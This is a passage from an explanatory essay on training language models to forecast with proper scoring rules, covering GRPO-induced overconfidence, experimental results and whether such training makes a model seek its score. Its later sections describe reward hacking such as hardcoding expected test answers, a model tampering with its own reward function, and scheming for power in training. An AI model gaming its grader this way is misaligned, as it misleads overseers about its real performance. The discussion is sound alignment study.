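The shifted target gives the same result in terms of odds:

q̃/(1 − q̃) = [q/(1 − q)] × [m/(1 − m)].

For q = 0.7, the target's odds are 7/3 times the odds of the current reports, so the reports keep rising and can match the target only at 1. For any q below 1/2, they fall toward 0 in the same way. If q is 1/2, the target equals the current reports, so a model that said 90% about coin tosses would get no correction.

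This analysis describes the average push at one moment in training, for large groups of answers based on the same evidence. The push disappears if all the answers in a group are identical, because every advantage is then zero, so training can stall before the reports reach certainty. It also weakens if the score differences become as small as the constant in the denominator, because the constant then dominates the denominator and the target moves back towards q. Ye and colleagues used a constant of one millionth, which is far too small to have this effect while the reports still differ noticeably.

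The distortion is also weak at the start of training if the model's reports are scattered evenly between 0 and 1, because the spread of scores is then the same whether or not the event happens. Bereket and Leskovec simulated groups of 1,000 answers about an event with a probability of 0.7. With scattered reports, the divided advantages were close to correct. Exaggerated answers got too much credit when the reports had concentrated around 0.7, and even more when the reports had become overconfident. A model can therefore learn accurate probabilities early in training and later become overconfident.

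### What the division did in practice

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on a simple forecaster, a table of adjustable numbers that picked one of 99 reports, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category of question. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random true rate of "yes", and used the logarithmic score as the reward. With standard GRPO, the model learned to report 0.01 for every category with a rate below one half and 0.99 for every category above it. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the model learned the true rates.

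To measure the difference, they sorted the reports into ten bins and averaged the gaps between each bin's average report and its observed frequency. This calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. A forecaster who says 99% about events that happen 75% of the time on average would have an error of about 0.24. Yet the model favoured the right answer on 75% of questions in both cases, because that depends only on whether a report is above or below one half.

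They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the results of real experiments in which biologists had turned down the activity of single genes in human cells. The model had to predict whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of gene activity. It wrote four answers per question. The test used genes absent from the training data.

| Calibration error | Synthetic questions | Gene experiments |
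|---|---|---|
| GRPO, standard | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

RLOO and PPO, two other reinforcement-learning methods, do not divide by the spread. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others, and PPO compares it with a learned prediction of the reward. All four methods got 67% or 68% of the answers right on the gene experiments. Standard GRPO might do better in practice than it did in these tests. Its score on separate validation questions began to fall early in training, and a developer who watched that score could have stopped sooner, but Bereket and Leskovec deliberately tested a late version to see where the reports would end up.

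Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2026 with a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, many of which have more than two possible outcomes. They used the Brier score and the logarithmic score as separate rewards, trained the model with and without the division for each, and tested each version on 3,188 forecasts. Their Brier loss is the sum of the squared errors for all outcomes, so it can be as high as 2.

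| Reward used in training | Brier loss with division | Brier loss without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model had a loss of 0.731 on the same questions, so training with the division made its forecasts worse than no training. Part of the gap in the first row comes from unusable answers rather than worse probabilities. The model trained with the division produced 121 such answers, each counted as a loss of 2, while the other model produced three. Leaving these out cuts the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. The second row doesn't have this problem, since both models produced about a dozen unusable answers.

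When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid for both models, the scores were still significantly worse with the division, but the accuracy of the models' top choices didn't differ significantly. The division mainly harmed calibration, and the models trained with it were overconfident. A developer would have missed this problem by checking only how often the outcome a model rated most likely happened.

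Ye and colleagues caution that with more than two outcomes, the distortion is not always overconfidence. Suppose three candidates have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%. The model's reports are close to these numbers and vary only in the front-runner's share, with the rest always split 7 to 5 between the other two. Under the Brier score, the formula for the shifted target gives 30%, 36% and 34%. The forecast becomes flatter, and the front-runner loses the lead. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is sharper than the truth if the reports have smaller spreads for more likely outcomes, but not every set of reports meets that condition.

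Both papers fix this by leaving out the division, and Turtel and colleagues also leave it out. Without the division, the method is often called Dr. GRPO, after a variant that other researchers had proposed for different reasons.

### Floors, unreadable answers and ties to the starting model

Developers make other changes to the score for practical reasons, and some of them slightly alter which report is best. Under the logarithmic score, a single confident mistake could dominate a whole round of training. When Ye and colleagues train with this score, they treat any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001, which caps the penalty at about −6.9. They prove that the capped score is no longer proper. Suppose an event has a 0.2% chance of happening. A report of 0.2% has an expected score of −0.0144, while a report of 0 has an expected score of −0.0138, because it incurs no penalty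 if the event doesn't happen and only the capped penalty if it does. With this cap, 0 is the best report for any event with a chance below about 0.27%.

Turtel and colleagues avoid this by moving any report outside the range from 0.001 to 0.999 to the nearest end of that range before scoring it. A report of 0 therefore counts as 0.001 whatever the outcome. The Brier score doesn't need this step. Because reports below 0.001 all score the same, the rule is still proper but not strictly proper at the extremes, and it can't train a model to distinguish a risk of one in 2,000 from a risk of one in a million.

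A model sometimes produces an answer with no readable probability, and the algorithm still has to score it. Turtel and colleagues give such answers −1 under the Brier score and −8 under the logarithmic score, so that a garbled answer never does better than a valid forecast. Ye and colleagues also subtract points for badly formatted answers and for calls to search tools that don't exist. They show that these penalties don't change the best policy, as long as the model can forecast optimally and follow the format at the same time. Penalties can still affect the course of training, and when the algorithm divides by the spread of the scores, they can shrink the differences between readable answers. Adding an unreadable answer with a score of −1 to the four in the earlier table would raise the spread for an event that happens from 0.08 to 0.35, and the differences between the readable answers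 would count for less than a quarter as much.

A third common addition to the reward is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is meant to protect the model's other abilities. Developers often subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's answers and the starting model's. This pulls forecasts towards those of the starting model, even when they were inaccurate. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(expected score/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model's reports are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the event's true probability is 0.7, and the reward is the negative Brier score. With β at 0.02, the trained model's reports would centre on 0.6. With β at 0.001, they would centre on 0.69.

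Turtel and colleagues dropped this penalty so that the score alone determines the reward. Bereket and Leskovec kept it in all their runs on the gene experiments, with β at 0.001. The versions without the division had calibration errors of only about 0.04, so a penalty of that size did little harm there.

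## What have language models trained on forecast scores learned?

A developer who trains a model to forecast needs thousands of outcomes, and waiting for them would take months. Turtel and colleagues avoided the wait by training offline on past events. They gave the model only news from before the forecast date, as with the ceasefire question in the previous section, and a separate resolver used later articles to record whether the event had happened. The resolver had no access to the forecast or the reasoning, so a convincing answer couldn't earn the model a better label. The forecast also couldn't affect the event, which was already over.

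This works only if the model gets no information from after the forecast date. Otherwise, training rewards it for reproducing the answer. Later information can leak in through the articles or the pretraining data. Ye and colleagues ruled out leaks through pretraining by using only events from after their starting model was released.

### Five proper scores

Turtel and colleagues published their experiment in August 2026. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that builds forecasting models. Another is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The team collected 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026, using 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, five separate times with the same questions, settings and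 number of training steps, changing only the score between runs.

All five scores are strictly proper. Two are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The third is the spherical score, which makes the improper linear score (the probability given to what happened) proper by dividing it by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), differ in which decisions they emphasize. In the umbrella example, the Brier score gave equal weight to every threshold c for carrying an umbrella. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to thresholds around 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) to thresholds around 50%.

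The table shows how the models did on the test questions. The last column is the chance that a model gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't.

| Score used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
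| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

All five trained models beat the original by more than chance would explain. A forecaster who always said 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would get a Brier score of 0.204. The original model beats this by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage over a constant forecast.

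We can't tell from the table whether the Brier score or the logarithmic score is better for training. Turtel and colleagues trained three more models on each, changing only the random seed. This time the models trained on the logarithmic score did slightly better, with an average Brier score of 0.1651 against 0.1662. The three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so the random seed made more difference than the choice of training score. The models trained on the logarithmic score were also better calibrated on average, but one of the three was about as badly calibrated as the Brier-trained ones.

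The model trained on Beta(8,8) did worst, possibly because this score barely distinguishes one low forecast from another. Most of the training events didn't happen, so accurate forecasts for them were often low. If an event has a 5% chance and the model reports 15%, the expected penalty under Beta(8,8) is about a hundredth of what it would be if the same total weight were spread evenly over all thresholds, as in the Brier score. Beta(8,8) is strictly proper, so a model trained on it would still learn accurate probabilities with unlimited data, but after 200 training steps this one was almost as badly calibrated as the original. Turtel and colleagues trained only one model on this score, so bad luck may have contributed. Its answers were also about seven times as long as those of the spherical-trained model, so the five models didn't use equal amounts of computation.

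### Where the improvement came from

Two models can get the same Brier score by making different mistakes. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the improvement into three parts:

- **Bias** is a tendency to forecast too high or too low on average.
- **Information** is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks what happens.
- **Noise** is variation that has nothing to do with what happens.

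Turtel and colleagues estimate that, for the Brier-trained model, reduced bias lowered the expected Brier score by 5.8%, extra information by 3.7% and reduced noise by 0.4%. For the model trained on the logarithmic score, the figures were 6.1%, 1.3% and 2.6%. The repeat runs supported the finding that Brier training gave the models more information, while logarithmic training left them with less bias and noise. The study tested only one model and one set of questions, so it is unknown whether this difference would hold for others.

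A user can remove some noise without any training by asking the model the same question several times. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five answers, the original model's Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the improvement from Brier training.

Reduced bias accounts for more than half of the estimated improvement under each of the five scores. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did. Only 27% of the training events had happened, so a model could have achieved much of this improvement by learning that events in such questions usually don't happen and lowering all its forecasts. This helps on test questions from the same source, where 28.5% of the events happened, but it would make forecasts worse on a set of questions where most events happen.

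### Better searching or better reading

Turtel and colleagues gave their model the articles it used. In ALPHABET, the model (GLM-4.5-Air) has to find its own articles and can run short computer programs before it forecasts. Ye and colleagues trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events and tested it on 230 later ones, from March to May 2026.

Training reduced the Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626. This loss again covers all outcomes, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table above. Giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771. The model's top choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. On FutureX, a separate set of questions, the loss fell from 0.612 to 0.528. On the Polymarket events, the trained model did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general model from Anthropic, which scored 0.624 with the same tools. Both were well behind the crowd forecast. The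 ratio of the crowd's probability for the actual outcome to the model's (geometric mean) fell from about 2.1 before training to about 1.5 after.

Ye and colleagues call the two parts of a forecaster's expected shortfall, described in the previous section, the information gap and the reporting gap. Suppose the articles that the model retrieved support a probability of 60%, and the articles it missed would have moved this to 80% or 40% with equal probability. The model reports 50%. Its expected shortfall, on the single-event Brier scale, is the average of (0.8 − 0.5)² and (0.4 − 0.5)², which is 0.05. The information gap accounts for 0.04 of this, because the missed articles would have moved the probability by 0.2 in either direction, and 0.2² = 0.04. The reporting gap accounts for the other 0.01, which is (0.6 − 0.5)².

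Nobody knows the probability that the full archive supports, so Ye and colleagues couldn't measure the two gaps directly. Instead they saved the articles that the model had found before and after training, and had several models forecast from each set without searching. These are the Brier losses:

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
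|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model forecast better with the articles the model found after training than with those it found before, by 0.011 to 0.016. Two of these models came from other developers, so the newer articles must have been more useful in general, not just better suited to the model that found them. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Roughly four fifths of the improvement in this experiment therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, and one fifth from finding better evidence.

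The trained model also did better with no articles, by about 0.035. Giving every outcome the same probability would have produced a loss of 0.771. The untrained model did worse than that, at 0.801, and the trained model did about the same, at 0.765. So more than half of the advantage in reporting may come from avoiding overconfident guesses, which helps with or without articles.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether training a model to forecast the same event on several dates improves its forecasts. The loss was 0.626 with several dates per event and 0.668 with one. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event was settled. Letting the model keep notes from one date to the next didn't improve the results further.

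Skill from one kind of training may not carry over to a slightly different task. Ye and colleagues compared ALPHABET with OpenForecaster, a 2025 method from Chandak and colleagues that trains a model on articles retrieved for it. When the OpenForecaster model had to search for itself, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its loss on the Polymarket events was 0.765, slightly worse than the untrained model's, though the difference is within the margin of error. It did better than the untrained model on FutureX.

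### Training on market prices

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much the randomness of single outcomes slows learning. Levy trained a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the correct answer. In the other, Levy treated a correct answer of 40 as a 40% chance of "yes", drew a random "yes" or "no", and graded the model against 100 for "yes" or 0 for "no". After 512 problems, the model trained on correct answers got about 75% of them right. The model trained on random draws got about 65%, no better than a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

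Levy therefore replaced the outcomes of real events with prices from Polymarket. If the market price implies a probability m, the reward is

m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p),

which is highest at p = m. The reward no longer depends on a chance outcome, so far fewer questions are needed. After one pass through 512 questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had improved its average reward from −1.66 to about −0.42, while the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. But Levy's test also used market prices, so it measures how well the model predicts the traders' opinion. Where the traders are wrong, this reward teaches the model to repeat their mistake.

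In another experiment, Levy trained models on actual outcomes and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models learned to answer 50% to every question. Levy blamed the noise in the outcomes, and added in an October 2026 note that standard GRPO's division by the spread of the scores had weakened these results. That division usually pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1, so it doesn't obviously explain why the models settled on 50%. Later experiments by Turtel and by Ye, which used much larger models and more questions and left out the division, show that outcomes alone can be enough to train on.

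### How AI forecasters compare with people

The best AI forecasters of 2026 get much of their skill from sources other than training on scores. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test on events that haven't happened yet. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

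The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human side of the comparison hasn't been updated for two years. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

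On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. However, the human entrants weren't necessarily the best forecasters. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had written in Telling the Future (2026) that such tournaments were "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

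Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Most of these systems use general language models inside a "scaffold", a set of procedures for searching, checking and combining forecasts. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers from its autumn 2025 bot tournament and concluded that the choice of scaffold matters much more once everyone uses a frontier model. Lightning Rod Labs (2026) reported that its specialized model Foresight-v3, which runs on a single graphics processor, ranked fourth on ForecastBench in early July. The announcement doesn't describe how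 the company trained the model, so we can't count this result as a success for training on proper scores.

### Stated probabilities and credences

The experiments by Turtel and by Ye show that training on proper scores can make a model's forecasts more accurate and better calibrated on questions like those it trained on. They don't show that the model states its credence, because they only compare its reports with outcomes. The same report can come from different credences, as with the employee who gained from a high forecast. Training may have reduced the bias that Turtel and colleagues measured by lowering the model's credences, or only by teaching it to report numbers below its credences.

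A language model's forecasting skill doesn't always carry over to other ways of asking, though we might expect it to if the model had a single set of credences behind all its answers. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers forecasting research, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested language models on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. This is only weak evidence about what lies behind a trained model's reports, because the result concerns language models in general and people also find conditional questions hard.

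We can learn even less about motives from these experiments. A model might forecast well because training gave it better habits of reading evidence, or because it learned to work out which answer scores best. On resolved news questions scored with a proper rule, both would lead it to report the most accurate probability it could find.

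## Does training on scores make a forecaster seek a high score?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized for from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Whether a system searches for options that rank highly by some standard depends on its internal workings and can't be determined from its behaviour alone. Training on the Brier score optimizes a model for a low Brier loss, but the model may or may not choose its reported probabilities in order to get one.

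### Different reasons for the same report

Suppose a trained model reports 0.7 for events that happen 70% of the time. At least five dispositions (stable tendencies that carry over to situations unlike training) could explain this:

- The model has learned a procedure. It starts from how often similar events happen, adjusts for the news and states the result, without any aim that the number is meant to serve.
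- It values accuracy, and reports 0.7 because it wants its forecasts to match how likely things are.
- It predicts the resolver. Its report is the probability that the person or program recording the outcome will write "yes".
- It seeks the score. It works out which report it expects to score best and gives that one.
- It has some other aim, such as getting deployed or keeping its goals unchanged, and forecasts well because that helps.

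On ordinary questions with a reliable resolver, all five lead to p = q. They come apart in less ordinary situations:

| Disposition | The resolver makes predictable mistakes | The model can get a perfect score for a bad forecast | Nobody will score the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned procedure | Adjusts only if training taught it to | Forecasts as usual | Forecasts as usual |
| Valuing accuracy | Reports the event's probability | Declines | Forecasts as usual |
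| Predicting the resolver | Reports the probability of a recorded "yes" | Declines | Has no record to predict |
| Seeking the score | Reports the probability of a recorded "yes" | Accepts | Has no reason to try |
| Another aim | Does what serves the aim | Does what serves the aim | Does what serves the aim |

Real models are likely to be messier than these pure cases. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later, thinks a model's motivations could easily be mixed. A score-seeker might also try hard on a question that nobody will score, because it can't rule out that it is still in training. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes this as quite plausible.

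A learned procedure can also fail. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin. A forecaster that lowers all its probabilities because few of its training events happened would be making the same kind of mistake.

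A score-seeker that cares only about scores it will get soon would have little reason to think hard about an event ten years away, so questions that resolve late would expose it. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes a way to get useful long-range forecasts from such a model. The developers ask it to predict its own forecast at the next time step and reward it for getting close. They grade only the last forecast against the outcome. Suppose the model expects its next forecast to be 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability. It minimizes its expected squared error by reporting 0.6, which is also its credence in the event if the next forecast will be honest and well informed. Because each earlier forecast depends on the next one, a bad final forecast would make all the others unreliable.

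### Turner's argument

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a model by reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make it want reward, though many people have assumed it does. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A forecaster like this would rather get a perfect score for a forecast it knew was bad than make an excellent forecast that received no reward.

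Turner's main example is a robot that puts trash in a can. Each time it succeeds, a person presses a button, and an algorithm updates the robot so that it is more likely to do the same in similar situations. The decisions that led to those presses were about trash, so the updates build habits of recognizing trash and putting it away. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but that would mainly make it more likely to press the button again, and nothing in its history has made it care about that. If it has come to care about tidy rooms, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could train the robot to stop tidying.

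Training that selects for reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward. Turner answers the objection that it should produce such agents by pointing out that evolution selected for spreading genes, yet few people make that their aim. If a robot gets reward only when trash goes in the can, the algorithm can't favour a robot that wants reward over one that wants the trash in the can. The same goes for a forecaster, because answers that score well also give a high probability to what happened and usually come from sensible use of the evidence.

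Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, and people often summarize his view that way. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general for the methods he had in mind, which make certain actions more likely in certain situations. GRPO, for example, adjusts a model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, which may or may not strengthen the reasoning the model actually used. The corrected claim is weaker, and so more compatible with training creating a new motive.

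### Does reward hacking refute him?

Since 2022, language models have often cheated on programming tasks. For instance, a model asked to write a working function might instead write code that just returns the answers the tests expect. Developers call this reward hacking, and many readers took it as proof that models want reward after all.

Turner replied in December 2025 that the phrase covers two things. One is specification gaming, where a model finds an unintended way to produce output that earns more reward, as with the hardcoded answers. The other is reward optimization, where the model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it. His essay was about reward optimization, and he thinks nearly everything people have observed is specification gaming. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards tampering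 with its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

He also withdrew his 2022 assumption that an agent starts training without any idea of reward, so that other motives would form first. A language model's pretraining text includes material about rewards, graders and AI training, so the model may already produce thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

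His reply doesn't settle the question for forecasters. A forecaster can seek a high score without tampering, by choosing the report it expects to score best, and the tampering experiment didn't test for that. Turner says that we have no experimental data on this kind of reward optimization, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Even a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

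### Why training might favour score-seeking

Carlsmith makes the opposing case, though he agrees with Turner that the algorithm doesn't by itself determine what a model will want. He finds it natural to expect goals close to reward after long and varied training, because they lead to highly rewarded behaviour in every situation the training covers. Other goals sooner or later lose the model some reward. For example, a forecaster that likes interesting answers will score worse on questions where the dull answer is right, and training will push against that taste. Developers can speed this up by looking for the questions where the taste lowers the score most.

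A single goal could also have an advantage over many separate habits because, as Redwood Research suggests, a pattern of thought that applies to every task gets reinforced on every task. If a model is trained on programming, mathematics and forecasting, only the forecasting questions strengthen its habit of checking base rates, but all three could strengthen a habit of working out what the grader will reward. Turner acknowledged this possibility in his original essay, but added that training on many kinds of task selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded tasks themselves.

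A model must have some idea of how it is graded to seek a high score. Hubinger and his co-authors describe how an agent that forecasts technology stocks might get that idea. Its developers give it data about the AI industry to improve its forecasts, and it can learn about its own situation from the same data. A language model that reads news to make forecasts can learn about its situation in much the same way.

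Some critics go further and argue that a simple training algorithm can produce a model that pursues reward while it runs. Take a slot machine with two arms, only one of which pays. If a network has no memory and the left arm always pays during training, it learns to pull the left arm. If someone then swaps the arms, it goes on pulling the left one. A network that can see its past rewards, and that has trained through many swaps, behaves differently. After a swap it pulls the wrong arm a few times and then changes over, although its parameters are no longer changing. The same algorithm trained both networks, so we can't infer from the algorithm alone that a trained model won't track reward. (The example doesn't quite refute Turner. The second network may be treating reward as evidence about which arm pays, and we'd have to offer it reward without the pull to find out what it prefers.)

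### Why training might favour something else

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why training could settle on substitutes for the score. One is that substitutes require less reasoning. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to infer that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less reasoning. Similarly, a model that has learned to start from base rates doesn't need to rediscover on every question that base rates help its score. Another reason is that training changes a network in small steps, each of which has to improve the score given what is already there. That favours parts that are useful on their own over a motive to seek a high score, which helps only once the model can understand its grader.

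They also explain why the score might not separate two goals that the training data could in principle distinguish. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp on will both press as often as they can. The ten-second delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but the algorithm compares only the agents' behavior, which is the same.

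Theoretical arguments conflict on whether training would produce a forecaster with some other aim. Carlsmith argues that a huge variety of long-term goals could lead a model to perform well in training as a means to power, while few goals would directly motivate it to perform well. He puts the probability of a model performing well as a means to power at about 25%, which he calls a gut estimate. His estimate is also for systems much more capable than today's specialized forecasters. These systems would be somewhat better than humans, pursue goals coherently, understand their situation and have trained on long real-world tasks.

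He gives less weight to the related argument that training favors such goals because they can be simpler. If 1% of a model's capacity stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes up about a millionth of the whole, so choosing a simpler one saves little capacity. Redwood Research also argues against hidden aims, because a model that performs well only as a means to something else has to keep checking whether this is still its best strategy. If the answer is always yes during training, the check is useless and may disappear.

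None of these arguments includes a way to measure how strong the effect is. They show that several outcomes are possible, and the details of the task can make some outcomes more likely.

### What is different about forecasting

The models that Turtel and Ye trained received no scores while forecasting, so they couldn't adjust to their rewards within an episode as the network with the slot machine does. If a developer showed a model its recent scores before each new question, training would reward it for adapting to whatever had scored well.

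The outcome is also hidden from the forecaster. A programming agent can often run its tests, read them or edit them, so it may stumble on a way to pass them without solving the problem, and reinforcement learning then makes that trick more common. A forecaster that only writes a number has no such trick to find. According to textbook theorems, certain algorithms will find the highest-scoring policy, but Turner points out that these theorems rely on the agent trying everything, which no realistic agent does. A forecaster with search tools can try more things, and might find an article from after the forecast date that gives away the answer. But a forecaster that valued accuracy would read that article as well, so reading it wouldn't tell us much about the forecaster's motives.

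With a reliable resolver and a proper score, thinking about the score doesn't help a competent forecaster score better. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question. In four it estimates how likely the event is, and in the other four it works out which number will score best. If it reasons well, both approaches lead to the same report, so the two groups get the same advantage on average and the algorithm doesn't favour either approach. This only partly supports Turner's side, because training wouldn't push a forecaster towards score-seeking but also wouldn't remove the tendency from a model that already had it.

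Thinking about the score could still help a model that isn't yet competent. An overconfident model might write that the rule penalizes extreme mistakes, and lower its forecast from 95% to 80%. If that answer scores better than the others, the algorithm makes the whole answer more likely, including the remark about the rule. The remark is more likely to appear if the prompt mentions scoring, as Ye and colleagues' prompt does. This is one way a forecaster could come to seek a high score, but it could equally well just learn a habit of avoiding extreme numbers.

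A model that has learned about an imperfection in the reward can sometimes exploit it to score higher. When Ye and colleagues capped the logarithmic penalty, the best report for an event with a 0.2% chance became 0. An imperfection in the algorithm can instead work against a model that seeks a high score. If GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, the updates can favour a report of 0.8 for an event with a 70% chance, even though 0.7 has the better expected Brier score. Training would then push a model that sought the Brier score itself away from reporting 0.7. This case fits Redwood Research's distinction between an AI that seeks reward and one that seeks to have its actions reinforced.

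### When the resolver makes mistakes

The clearest exception to the rule that accuracy scores best comes from errors in the outcomes. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.10. If it happens, the resolver misses it 10% of the time. If it doesn't happen, the resolver wrongly records a "yes" 5% of the time. The chance of a recorded "yes" is then

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135.

The algorithm computes the score from the record. The proof that honesty minimizes the Brier loss still works with 0.135 in place of q, so the best-scoring report is 0.135. The same report scores best under every strictly proper score. False positives outnumber missed events here because the event is uncommon, and a third of the recorded "yes" answers are wrong.

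With these error rates, the best report for an event with a true chance of q is 0.05 + 0.85q. That is 5.85% for an event with a 1% chance, nearly six times too high, and about 86% for one with a 95% chance. The errors cancel only at q = 1/3.

In the original example, a model that reports 0.10 has an expected Brier loss of 0.1180, compared with 0.1168 for one that reports 0.135. It would take about 1,500 such questions for the difference to reach two standard errors above zero. The average parameter update still moves the model's report towards 0.135, and the effect can add up over a long training run.

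Training therefore distinguishes between two of the dispositions that score equally when outcomes are reliable. A forecaster that values accuracy, and understands the question to be about the event, will report 0.10 and score slightly worse on average than one that predicts the resolver and reports 0.135. Unlike with the button and the lamp, the two aims lead to different outputs here, so the algorithm can favour one of them. This difference also makes it harder to say what the developers have rewarded, because they meant to reward forecasts of the event but their scores reward forecasts of the record. Carlsmith separates models that pursue the thing a training process rewards from models that pursue the reward process itself, and he admits that the line can get blurry.

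Even so, a report of 0.135 doesn't show that the model seeks a high score. The table of adjustable numbers that Bereket and Leskovec trained has no representation of a resolver, but it would also settle on 0.135 if its training labels contained these errors, because those labels would record the event as happening 13.5% of the time.

Actual knowledge of the resolver starts to pay when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the resolver makes no mistakes on half the questions, which it settles from official records. It settles the other half from headlines, with 10% false positives and 20% missed events. The overall error rates are the same as before. For an event with a chance of 0.10, the best report is now 0.10 if the resolver uses official records and

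0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17

if it uses headlines. A model that reports 0.135 for both is off by 0.035 each time. By learning to tell the two kinds of question apart, it can improve its expected Brier loss by another 0.0012, as much as it gained by moving from 0.10 to 0.135 in the first place.

A model could adjust its forecasts to a particular resolver by using a learned rule, such as giving higher probabilities to questions about celebrity rumours. If it adjusted correctly to a new resolver from a description alone, without further training, that would be better evidence that it represents the resolver and reasons about it. But it might do so only because it takes the question to be about what the record will say. Careful human forecasters also read the fine print on how a question will resolve, and some of them just want to answer the question as written. To show that the model seeks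 a high score, we would need a case where it could score higher by predicting the record less accurately, such as when it is offered a perfect score for a bad forecast.

If the developers know the error rates, they can undo the distortion after training by subtracting 0.05 from the report and dividing the result by 0.85, which turns 0.135 back into 0.10. If they don't know the error rates, the best remedy is a more careful resolver.

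### Pretraining compared with training on outcomes

Pretraining also uses a strictly proper score, but it has less opportunity to reinforce score-seeking, because the model predicts existing text and writes no reasoning of its own that a good score could strengthen. Reinforcement learning on outcomes does strengthen such reasoning, so it can reinforce thoughts about the score whether or not they improved the forecast. Turner's point applies to both stages, since he holds that a training loss also shapes a model without thereby becoming its goal.

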